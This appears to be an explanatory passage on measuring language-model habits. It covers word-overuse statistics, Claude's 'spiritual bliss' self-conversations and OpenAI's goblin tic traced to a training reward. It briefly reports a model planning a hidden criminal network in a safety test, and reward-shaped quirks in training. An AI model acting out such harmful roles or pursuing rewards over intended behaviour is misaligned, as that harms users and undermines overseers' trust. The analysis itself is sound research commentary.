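Suppose a word occurs *a* times in *n* words from a model and *b* times in *m* words from people. We add to each side an imaginary text of *α*₀ words, in which every word appears at its normal rate, so that our word appears *α* times. This is an *informative Dirichlet prior*: "prior" because we settle it before looking at the counts, and "informative" because the rates come from real text. The log-odds ratio is then

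*L* = log[(*a* + *α*)/(*n* + *α*₀ − *a* − *α*)] − log[(*b* + *α*)/(*m* + *α*₀ − *b* − *α*)]

Each bracket contains the word's odds, its number of uses divided by the number of all other words. The uncertainty in *L* is roughly the square root of 1/(*a* + *α*) + 1/(*b* + *α*), and dividing *L* by that uncertainty gives a score called *z*. Scores above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 would be unusual if the two sides really used the word equally often.

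Suppose Joan compares 100,000 words from her assistant with 100,000 words written by people. She imagines a 10,000-word text in which, on average, "the" appears 500 times, "delve" once and "walrus" 0.1 times.

| Word | Assistant | People | Difference | Ratio | *L* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,150 | 5,000 | 150 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| delve | 50 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| walrus | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.71 | 1.7 |

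For "delve", *L* is almost exactly log(51/11), or 1.53. The uncertainty is √(1/51 + 1/11), or 0.33, so *z* is 1.53/0.33, or about 4.6. "The" has the largest difference and "walrus" has the largest ratio, but only "delve" has a *z* above 1.96.

Here, most of the improvement comes from dividing by the uncertainty. The prior matters more when a word is missing from one side, because it keeps the ratio finite, and when the samples are large enough for small differences in words like "the" to look important. In the Senate speeches, adding the prior removed "the", "of" and "not" from the top Republican words and brought in "infant" and "brutal".

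A common shortcut is to ignore words below some minimum count, but Monroe and colleagues point out that the list then fills up with words just above the minimum. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) shows some of this. Juzek had a GPT-4.1 model complete 100,000 half-sentences from English news, then ranked its words by how much more often they appeared there than in the real endings. He required at least 20 appearances. Five of his top ten words appeared between 24 and 44 times, including "introspective" and "firsthand". "Additionally" ranked first, with 421 appearances against none in the human endings, ahead of "emphasize", with 5,180 against 16.

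A high *z* score can be misleading. If we test 26,657 words, as many as in Kobak and colleagues' main analysis, about 1,300 will pass 1.96 by chance even if there are no real differences. The formula also counts total mentions, so a single story about a walrus could give "walrus" a high score.

### Choosing what to compare with

*Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a Mandarin construction, found between 2.38 and 8.68 uses per 10,000 characters in text from commercial models and 0.942 in human text. Compared with human text, the commercial models clearly overuse it. But ten of the twelve smaller open models given the same prompts used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. Against that baseline, people would also seem to overuse it.

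Juzek's half-sentences are a good choice for comparing a model with people, because the journalist and the model continued the same words. This rules out differences in topic, though not every difference in the task, since the journalist was writing an article and the model was only finishing a sentence.

Comparing a model with other models gives different results depending on which ones are chosen. Juzek measured the correlation between different models' rankings of overused words, where 1 means identical order. Repeating the procedure with the same model and different sentences gave 0.96. The correlation was 0.85 between the GPT model and Claude Haiku, but 0.46 between GPT and Gemini. Someone who checked a word GPT overuses only against Claude might therefore conclude that all chatbots overuse it, while a comparison with Gemini might suggest that they don't.

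Models can also agree strongly on one answer. As its main example, *Artificial Hivemind* reports that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, the answers formed two groups, comparing time to a river or to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues tried nearly the same prompt on 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They also tried eleven other subjects, and the answers about time were among the least varied. So the models do share a habit of comparing time to a river, but this example exaggerates how alike they are in general.

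Language models are easy to tell apart by their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. The chatbots differed mainly in how often they used particular words, but some differences remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text.

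These findings are compatible because a classifier can combine hundreds of small differences that no reader would notice. Two models might both compare time to a river and still differ in how often they write "however". *Machine individuality* (2026) found a similar mixture when models rated words on various scales. What the models had in common accounted for the largest share of the variation (32.1%), but each model also differed consistently from the others. High accuracy in identifying a model is therefore weak evidence that it overuses any particular word.

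An earlier version of the same model is the right comparison for someone who thinks an update changed its style, but a poor one for detecting a long-standing habit, because both versions may have it. Juzek's GPT-4.1 ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Just removing the short system prompt lowered the correlation for English to 0.90. A user who notices a change in an app may be seeing new instructions rather than a new model, so a fair test of two versions has to give both the same system prompt.

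### Do people teach models to delve?

Comparing versions from different stages of training can also help find the cause of a habit. In one later stage, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train the model to write more like the chosen ones. If those people slightly favoured answers with words like "delve", the model could learn to overuse such words.

Juzek and Ward's first study gave this idea only modest support. Their 21 words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text was an unlikely explanation. They also looked into Hern's suggestion that the words came from the English, particularly Nigerian English, of African workers who rated answers. The words weren't especially common in any variety of English they checked, but most of their samples had only about a million words, which isn't many for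 studying a rare verb. When they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, the result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had heard that it was a sign of AI.

A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before post-training and one from after it. Both continued the same 9,853 half-abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the earlier version to 51.4 in the later one, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the later version used significantly more, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts. This is good evidence that post-training increased the overuse. But post-training included example conversations and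 safety training as well as training on people's preferences, so the comparison can't show that those preferences were responsible.

To test the preferences directly, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire people in the Global South for such work. For each choice, participants compared two abstracts about the same research, one with many of the words favoured by the later Llama and one with few. After Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them were for the abstract with more of the words. They reported that a preference this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* < 0.01).

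The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran an analysis that allows for this and reported a *z* of 33.2, but it compares the share choosing the wordier style with 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Dividing that share, 52.4%, by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 49% to 55%, and *z* against 50% is only about 1.5. The experiment also did not test "delve" itself, because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing one of the 21 best-known AI words. Participants were even slightly less likely to choose the abstracts with "nuanced", the word that had increased most.

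A small preference could still have a large effect after training on many thousands of choices. Juzek and Ward conclude only that human feedback is "at least partly" responsible. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports their conclusion more firmly, with human feedback as the most likely origin. Nobody has traced "delve" to a single training signal, though this can be done for some words, such as "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers.

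Post-training doesn't always strengthen a habit, either. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in essays from another pair of Llama models and found four in 8,186 words before post-training and none in 9,241 words after. OpenAI's models used as many as 14 per 1,000 words. The study concludes that training on human feedback determines the outcome, but four dashes are weak evidence. If both Llama versions used them at the same rate, all four would fall in the earlier version's text about 5% of the time.

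### When people pick up the words

Excess-word studies assume that we know how people would write without language models. That becomes harder to estimate if people learn new habits from the models.

Published writing is poor evidence that people have picked up a model's words, because a model may have written some of it. Juzek found that the words GPT-4.1 overused most became 15.1% more common in news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, averaged across 34 languages, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. Journalists may have started using the overused words themselves, or they may have pasted in text from a model. In eight languages, including Korean and Japanese, the overused words became less common, possibly because the mix of news sites had changed.

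Unscripted speech is better evidence, since nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compared the share of podcast episodes containing "delve" with an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT. In spontaneous conversation on science and technology podcasts, the share rose above that estimate after ChatGPT's release, then began to fall back around the time people were learning to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which people joked about less, stayed above their expected levels. Some speakers may have picked up the words from colleagues or articles rather than from a chatbot, but their speech would still have changed.

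Holzwarth and colleagues accept that their projection of human writing becomes less reliable each year, because some people copy the models' style and others avoid it. They expect both effects to be smaller than that of direct editing by models, and their estimates broadly agree with surveys of researchers. Human text of the same genre is now hard to find in biomedicine. A new model that used "these" in 60% of its abstracts would be 27 points above the 33% expected of human writers in December 2025. Comparing it with abstracts actually published that month would hide most of that gap, because 50% of them used the word and a model had already edited many of them.

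Text from before November 2022 avoids this problem, but it misses changes that would have happened anyway. Almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared.

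## The "spiritual bliss" state in Claude's conversations with itself

Researchers can compare a model's scientific abstracts with abstracts that people wrote before 2022, but they have no such baseline for a *self-interaction*, a conversation between two copies of the same model, because people have never written anything quite like it. Even so, one of the best-known recurring themes in any language model comes from self-interactions. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that copies of the model, left to talk freely, went from discussing consciousness to thanking each other profusely, and then to spiritual language, Sanskrit, strings of emoji and blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

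In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Calling bliss an *attractor state* therefore implies both that it is common and that conversations settle there even when they begin somewhere else.

### What Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them a minimal instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. By turn 30, most had moved on to themes like cosmic unity. Users had posted similar exchanges with earlier Claude models, and Anthropic cites a few.

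The figure of 90–100% covers only the turn to philosophy. Anthropic says "most" for the spiritual stage, without giving a number. Later writers have tended to conflate the two. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, apply the 90% to the whole progression, including the symbols at the end.

The turn to philosophy is also the less surprising part. In the openings that Anthropic prints, each copy already has the information that it is talking to another AI, and neither has a task. Two people from the same small town who met abroad would probably talk about the town. The situation led to the topic, much as Brittany led Joan's assistant to lighthouses, though it's harder to see why it would lead to Sanskrit.

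Opus 4 also entered the state in automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one of them, it began by planning a hidden criminal network and finished with verse about a "gateless gate". This 13% is better evidence of an attractor than the 90%, because these conversations started far from the theme. But Anthropic doesn't say how many tests there were or what criteria it used to decide that a conversation had entered the state.

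Anthropic then repeated the free conversations but let either copy end the exchange at any time. They ended it after about seven turns, once they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, and typically didn't reach a spiritual stage. So in the free conversations, the spiritual stage, which is the most famous part of the phenomenon, appeared mainly when the copies couldn't end the exchange.

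### One conversation with 2,725 spirals

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 self-interactions of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times. "Dance" and "eternal" each appeared in at least 99% of them, an average of 60 and 54 times respectively.

We can learn much less from other entries in the table. "Every" comes second, ahead of "dance" and "eternal", and the top twelve also include "always", "word", "never" and "feel". These are common English words, and Anthropic gives no baseline for them. It doesn't give the length of the transcripts either, so we can't turn 68 uses of "every" into a rate and compare it with ordinary prose.

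The share of transcripts containing "every", which is 100%, doesn't help. If people use the word once in 2,500 words on average, about 98% of ordinary 10,000-word conversations would contain it. Transcript share works well for rare words and short texts, but for common words in long texts it is always close to 100%.

For the emoji, though, transcript share is very informative. Here are six of the twelve that Anthropic lists, with the last column worked out from the others:

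| Emoji | Share of transcripts | Average uses | Most in one transcript | Share of all uses from that transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizzy star | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 | 9% |
| Glowing star | 57% | 16.8 | 295 | 9% |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 | 5% |
| Om symbol | 32% | 10.6 | 180 | 8% |
| Two hearts | 19% | 7.2 | 226 | 16% |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 | 91% |

The spiral ranks third of the twelve by average use, at 15.0 per transcript. That makes about 3,000 spirals over 200 transcripts, but 2,725 of them were in a single transcript. (Anthropic notes that the number is not a typo.) Without that transcript, the average falls to about 1.4, which would rank the spiral tenth. It appeared in 33 of the 200 transcripts.

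### How a theme feeds on itself

Words cluster in human writing too. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000), the computational linguist Kenneth Church asked how likely a text that mentions Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, is to mention him again. If 1% of articles contained a given name and each mention were independent, about 1 article in 10,000 would contain it twice. Church found that the true figure for such words is closer to 1 in 200, or half of the articles that contain the name at all. The effect was strong for names and technical terms and weaker for function words.

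Writers repeat a person's name because the article is about that person. A language model also repeats words because its own output becomes part of its context. After a reply that consists only of spirals, the model has very little else to continue.

This feedback is stronger when a model talks to itself. Each copy has been trained to be responsive, so it takes up themes from the other's messages and repeats them in its replies. Neither copy changes the subject the way a user eventually would in an ordinary chat.

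Pólya's urn, a well-known probability model, shows how feedback alone can produce a lopsided result. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Every run starts with even odds, but the final share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. In one run out of ten, it ends up above 90%. Someone who saw only that run might conclude that the urn was strongly biased towards red.

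The urn models the spirals fairly well, since one conversation had thousands of them and most had none, but it doesn't fit the conversations as a whole. If feedback alone shaped them, one would fill up with spirals, another with chess and another with recipes. Yet "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations and "eternal" in 199. Either the copies tended toward the same themes from the beginning, or the set-up pushed them all in the same direction.

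### Long conversations and few observations

Because themes cluster within conversations, anyone who counts turns or mentions will overestimate how much evidence they have. Survey statisticians measure the problem with the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance of an estimate becomes because the observations come in groups:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of turns in each conversation, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two turns from the same conversation. The design effect is 1 when those turns are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0) and *m* when they are all alike (*ρ* = 1). The formula comes from adding up variances, where each turn contributes its own variance plus a fraction *ρ* of it for each of the *m* − 1 other turns.

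Suppose we label every turn in 200 conversations of 30 turns as spiritual or not, which gives 6,000 labels. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the 6,000 labels carry as much information as about 387 independent ones. If half of the turns are spiritual, the margin of error on that share grows from about 1.3 percentage points to about 5.

Making the conversations longer hardly helps. With 300 turns each, we would have 60,000 labels, equivalent to about 399 independent ones. Running ten times as many conversations of the original length would give the equivalent of about 3,870. The easiest remedy is to count each conversation once, as transcript share does. Even then, 200 conversations that start from a handful of similar instructions do not provide 200 independent tests of what the model does when unconstrained.

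### Counting again in 2026

For its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the experiment on several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations with itself, again 30 turns long, starting from different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". This time Anthropic labeled each conversation with one dominant topic and one end state.

The dominant topic varied widely between models. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked most often about the conversation itself (50%), Opus 4.6 about the performative side of the exchange (46%), and Mythos Preview about uncertainty (50%).

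Anthropic's text gives no figure for Opus 4. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary, estimates it by eye at about 35% from Anthropic's bar chart. That is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's remark that the earlier models gravitated "overwhelmingly" towards consciousness. If the estimate is roughly right, the gap between it and the 90–100% reported in 2025 could still come from a stricter way of counting rather than a change in the model. A conversation that spends five turns on consciousness and twenty-five on poetry explores consciousness, but its dominant topic is poetry.

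The apparent drop from 72% to under 5% should also be read with care. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview most often opens by expressing curiosity about its own experience and asking how the other copy feels. Anthropic's caption says the "uncertainty" is about the model's experiences. In 2025, Anthropic had counted conversations about consciousness, self-awareness or the copies' "own existence and experience", and most people would say that conversations about this uncertainty fit that description. According to the same online summary, another 30% of Mythos Preview's conversations were introspection. Together with the 50%, that would put about 80% of the model's conversations within the 2025 description. The newer model sounds more doubtful and less rapturous, but its subject may have changed much less than the percentages suggest.

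The way conversations ended changed more clearly. Anthropic now described spiritual bliss as long sequences of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended that way. From the 4.5 generation onward, the state "disappears entirely". Conversations usually shrank to single emoji with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (66%) and Opus 4.6 (57%), while 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude. In one of these, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye and agreed to stop, but kept exchanging farewells.

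Anthropic also compares average emoji use per conversation, which ranges from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 down to 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Given the spirals, we should be suspicious of an average as high as 1,306. The twelve emoji in the 2025 table add up to only about 110 per conversation for Opus 4, a very similar model. Opus 4.1 may simply use far more emoji, but a few conversations with extremely high counts could also account for much of the difference, and a median would have shown which explanation was right.

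Anthropic has since published cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Their tables of contents list no section on self-interactions, though figures could still appear elsewhere in the cards.

### Do other models have attractors of their own?

Ko and Geiping had several companies' models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each debate was between either two copies of one model or two different models. The researchers used a program to convert each message into 384 numbers, with similar numbers for messages with similar meanings. They then subtracted the average for each topic, so that the results reflected how a model talks more than what it was talking about.

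The self-debates began close together and moved apart, with each model's debates ending in their own region. To check whether the assigned roles caused this, Ko and Geiping replaced the "supporter" and "opposer" with two neutral discussants, and the models' debates still separated. They ran some debates three times, and the repeats ended in similar places.

One of their measures is weaker than it looks. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own end points. They read a score above 1 as a sign that the model has a region of its own. All the models score above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, but no model could have scored lower. If *W*ₐ and *W*ᵦ are the spreads of the two models and *d* is the distance between their centres, the score is

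1 + (*W*ᵦ + *d*²)/*W*ₐ

Two models with exactly the same end points would score 2, and half of the scores are below 2. The models may still end up in different places, since even small shifts in 384 dimensions can be consistent enough to detect. But the evidence for separate regions has to come from the repeated runs and the neutral discussants.

Unlike self-interactions, the debates between different models show how one model influences another. The models pulled each other out of their usual regions, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved little and drew its partners towards it, and they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners. In Anthropic's experiment, Haiku 4.5 was also the model that talked mostly about the conversation itself. Two teams using different instructions and measures noticed the same trait, which makes it one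 of the better supported findings about any model's conversational habits.

Ko and Geiping found that models tend to have characteristic end points, but none of this is evidence of bliss in particular. Bliss may have been the end point of one generation of Claude.

### Did the state disappear?

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), a study from Oxford, contradicts Anthropic's statement that the state is gone from the 4.5 generation onward. The study had seven models talk to copies of themselves. It reports that Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash settled into spiritual bliss within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

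| | Anthropic, April 2026 | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "You may act freely in this open-ended context", in different phrasings | Complete freedom to explore any direction that "calls to you" |
| Conversations per model | 200 | 5 in the main experiment |
| Length | 30 turns | 60 messages, 30 from each copy |
| What counts as bliss | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | Spiritual language, or very compressed and symbolic messages |
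| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No cases | Reaches the state early and stays |

Five dialogues are very few, but chance cannot explain the disagreement. If Anthropic found no cases in 200 conversations, the true rate under its conditions is probably below 1.5%. At that rate, the chance that all five dialogues would reach the state is less than one in a billion, and the chance that even one would is only about 7%. So the two teams must have run the conversations differently or counted different things as the state.

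The instructions differ in tone. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, invited it to pursue whatever "emerges naturally", and asked it to engage "authentically and thoughtfully". This wording already sounds slightly contemplative, and it is closer to Anthropic's 2025 instructions than to its 2026 ones. If "30 turns" in Anthropic's experiment means 30 messages in all, the Oxford dialogues were also twice as long.

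Results from Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the opening matters. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, all five ordinary dialogues, which began with "Hello!", reached the state. In three others they kept the instruction and changed only the first message, to an arithmetic problem, and none reached it. They argue that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, because models reach it from different starting points. But if one arithmetic problem can prevent the state, the range of starting points that lead to it must be fairly small. That is also hard to reconcile with Opus 4's 13%, unless the tendency towards the state was much stronger in Opus 4 than in DeepSeek.

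The definitions differ even more. In an example from Sonnet 4.5 that Lopez-Sola and colleagues place in their most advanced phase, the copies write short italic lines about gratitude, peaceful silence and recognition, and one declares the exchange "Complete". This closely resembles the stillness that Anthropic described for Opus 4 in 2025, but it has none of the capitals, infinity symbols or celebratory emoji Anthropic described in 2026. Anthropic's newer categories also include conversations that dwindle to single emoji or blank messages, some of which might count as bliss under the Oxford definition.

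Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a language model to sort the dialogues, and their instructions left it little room to conclude that the pattern was absent. They told the model that it was identifying phases of the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor", that this was a documented pattern, and that there were six phases. They gave it no option to answer that a dialogue belonged to none of them. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the dialogues it assessed were between copies of itself.

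A single scale can hide an apparent attractor, as it did with Grok 4.3. Copies of the model invented a court case about a flood and followed it through hearings, motions and appeals, with message after message beginning "Let's stay inside the flood docket". This looks like an attractor too, and a strange one, but the judge rating the conversation put it in phase 1, "initialization", the phase for ordinary exchanges at the start of a conversation.

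The researchers knew that a dialogue winding down in farewells also becomes short and repetitive, so it could be mistaken for their sixth phase. They therefore accepted phase 6 only if the dialogue had already spent some time in phase 4 or above. But phase 4 is the expression of gratitude, which is also common when two polite assistants keep saying goodbye, so this rule may not exclude long farewells.

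They do have some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's labels. Using the same kind of numerical representation as Ko and Geiping, they found an axis that separates bliss dialogues from the rest, with a correlation of −0.77 in the later turns. But the axis also separates the models from one another, and nearly all the bliss dialogues come from four of them, so it may partly measure which model is talking.

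Their most practical result has the same problem. When they placed a finished dialogue before a set of harmful requests, the models generally gave safe answers more often, and the gain was larger after dialogues that had reached bliss. But the bliss and non-bliss dialogues came largely from different models, and on DeepSeek a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say that much of the effect may come from long, open-ended conversation rather than spiritual content.

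The most likely explanation of the conflict is that Sonnet 4.5 no longer produces the noisy version of the state that Anthropic was counting in 2026, but can still produce the quiet version when the instruction encourages it. A simple test would be to run Sonnet 4.5 200 times with each instruction and score every conversation by both definitions. The two sets will differ under either definition if the instruction matters most, whereas the same conversations will get different scores under the two definitions if the choice of definition matters more.

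### Where the six phases came from

Lopez-Sola and colleagues took their phases from Recursive Labs, which describes itself as a research collective founded by David Kim and Caspian Keyes. The group set out the scheme in 2025 in *Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, posted on a forum run by the AI company Hugging Face. It claims that its work covers 1,500 conversations between models, across three architectures. It attributes the state to "Recursive Coherence Dynamics", in which a system tries to keep its representations coherent while observing itself. It also claims that the state strongly resists attempts to redirect it, but the arithmetic dialogues contradict this, at least for DeepSeek.

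The same discussion contains a second essay, which compares Claude with Langton's ant, a simple program that moves over a grid of squares and eventually settles into a repeating path. Its writer thought that both the ant and Claude kept returning to spirals, and took Anthropic's emoji table as confirmation because the spiral appeared with "extraordinary frequency". The essay cites 2,725 uses of the spiral against 511 of the next emoji, but each figure is the highest count in any single transcript. The spiral ranked eleventh out of twelve emojis by the share of transcripts that contained it. The writer then builds on this mistake to propose a general principle that all recursive systems evolve towards spirals.

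Claude may have contributed to the group's other work. The page for Recursive Labs' *recursionOS* links to a manifesto and to "shell-based experiments" hosted as public Claude artifacts, which are documents people make in conversations with the model. This doesn't show that Claude helped write the six phases. If Claude did help, a Claude model would have been sorting Claude's conversations into categories that came partly from Claude.

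A scheme from an unreliable source can still be useful, and these phases follow Anthropic's 2025 description fairly closely. But they can't confirm that description, because anyone who sorts conversations into the stages Anthropic described will tend to find those stages. The theory, Recursive Coherence Dynamics, has also gained some authority by repetition. Mindplex's magazine article *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* calls it the most sensible explanation so far.

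### Explanations of the drift

Anthropic says that the state emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors". This rules out a deliberate cause but not an accidental one.

The writer Scott Alexander proposed in 2025 that the state develops from small leanings. As Ko and Geiping summarise his account, each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, and the effect compounds over many turns. A model that starts out a little warm and a little interested in consciousness would end up ecstatic.

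This account fits the evidence well. It explains why the first seven turns contain thanks but no ecstasy, and why the state was much less common in safety tests, where the other party kept returning to its own purpose. The debates between different models confirm that partners influence each other. But the account doesn't explain why the initial leaning was towards the spiritual, since the same process should turn a slight leaning towards puns into a conversation full of puns.

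The blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for this leaning, which Ko and Geiping also summarise. On this view, post-training teaches the model to play an assistant but never fully specifies what the assistant is like, so the model fills the gaps from patterns in its training text. With no user or task, it has little to go on except the character's own nature. In books and films, AIs that are left alone and asked what they want to talk about quite often choose the question of whether they are conscious.

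The idea is plausible, but it could fit almost any result. Spiritual bliss, Haiku's comments on the conversation and Grok's flood litigation could all be what a half-written character does when nobody is directing it. The idea would be more useful if it made a specific prediction, such as that describing the assistant in more detail during post-training would weaken the drift. The changes between generations of Claude are consistent with this prediction, but Anthropic changed many other things at the same time.

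The two accounts can both be true, since one explains why the conversations drift and the other explains where they drift to. Kyle Fish and Sam Bowman, researchers at Anthropic, discussed the state in a 2025 interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, which Ko and Geiping cite for the view that it remains poorly understood.

A simpler factor, which has had less attention, is that the copies in these experiments usually had to keep talking. When Opus 4 could stop, it stopped after about seven turns, and more than half of Mythos Preview's conversations ended with talk about how to end them. Anthropic observes that, without an outside objective, the models either signal that the conversation should end or drift into repetitive loops. Some of the silence, folded hands and single symbols may appear because the two assistants have nothing left to say but the software requires another message.

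### Does Claude prefer to talk about consciousness?

Anthropic tested Opus 4's preferences directly in the same system card, and the result gives little support to the idea that Claude likes this subject or even seeks out bliss.

In the test, the model chose between two tasks at a time, as Mythos Preview later did in a similar test by Anthropic. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type and likely impact, and options such as "Do nothing" served as a neutral point. The model ranked 87.2% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of beneficial ones. It also favoured tasks that let it do as it liked and, more weakly, easier tasks, but it showed no consistent preference for any topic.

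In its overview of the findings, Anthropic writes that Claude preferred "creative, helpful, and philosophical interactions" across several kinds of experiment. The choice test doesn't support the word "philosophical". A poem about a philosophical concept was among the highest-rated tasks, but so was a guide to building a water filter. The support probably comes from Claude's conversations with itself and from its conversations with users, in which it often sounded happy while discussing philosophy. If so, Anthropic was treating what the model often does, and how it sounds while doing it, as evidence of what it would choose.

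The choice test can't rule out an interest in consciousness either. Its topics were as broad as science and the humanities, so a liking for one narrow subject could easily go undetected. A model might also choose a water filter task over an essay about its own experience because it has learned to put useful work first, and still return to its own experience whenever there is nothing useful to do.

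Opus 4's comments on its self-interactions don't match its behaviour. When Anthropic showed it transcripts, it responded with wonder, said the interactions were joyous if some form of experience was present, and concluded that they should continue. Yet the copies that were free to continue left after about seven turns. They may not have known how the conversation would develop, and an assistant learns to end conversations politely whether or not it would like more. Leaving early is therefore only weak evidence of dislike, and it isn't evidence that the copies were seeking bliss.

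A fairer test would let the copies choose during the conversation. At several points, researchers could offer each copy three options in random order: continue, switch to a subject from a list, or stop. They would run the same test on conversations they had started on other subjects, such as bridges or tax law. If copies discussing consciousness chose to continue more often than copies discussing bridges, and copies discussing bridges often switched to consciousness when it was on the list, that would be good evidence that they prefer consciousness. If they left both subjects at the same rate, then the conversations just tend to move toward consciousness without the copies preferring it.

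## Goblins in ChatGPT: a theme traced to its cause in training

Nobody has traced Claude's spiritual bliss to a particular part of its training, but OpenAI tried to do this for ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) attributes the habit mainly to a reward used in training one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The evidence is good, but it includes no experiment that removed the reward.

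### From a few sightings to a count

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

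This procedure was better than the one behind the remark about Mark Fisher. One person noticed the words, but OpenAI then counted them in a far larger set of conversations, where that person's sightings could hardly affect the result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation with so many conversations. It would still help to know how many other words OpenAI checked, and how much the use of an ordinary rare word varies from month to month.

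A rise of 175% means goblins appeared 2.75 times as often. That could be a change from 4 in every million responses to 11, which no user would notice, or from 4 in every hundred to 11, which would be hard to miss. OpenAI doesn't state the absolute rate for any model, though it says the prevalence "did not look especially alarming" at the time.

In March 2026, employees and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* repeated this as a fact about ChatGPT in general. OpenAI's next finding shows that the claim can't have been true for most users.

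### Two thirds of the goblins in 2.5% of the responses

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which added a system prompt telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing the second share by the first gives the rate of mentions compared with the average:

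| | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Rate compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 times |
| Everything else | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 times |

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 27 times as often as the average response. But that average includes the Nerdy responses, which raise it considerably. The Nerdy rate was about 78 times the rate in all other responses, and this *rate ratio* better measures how unusual the Nerdy responses were.

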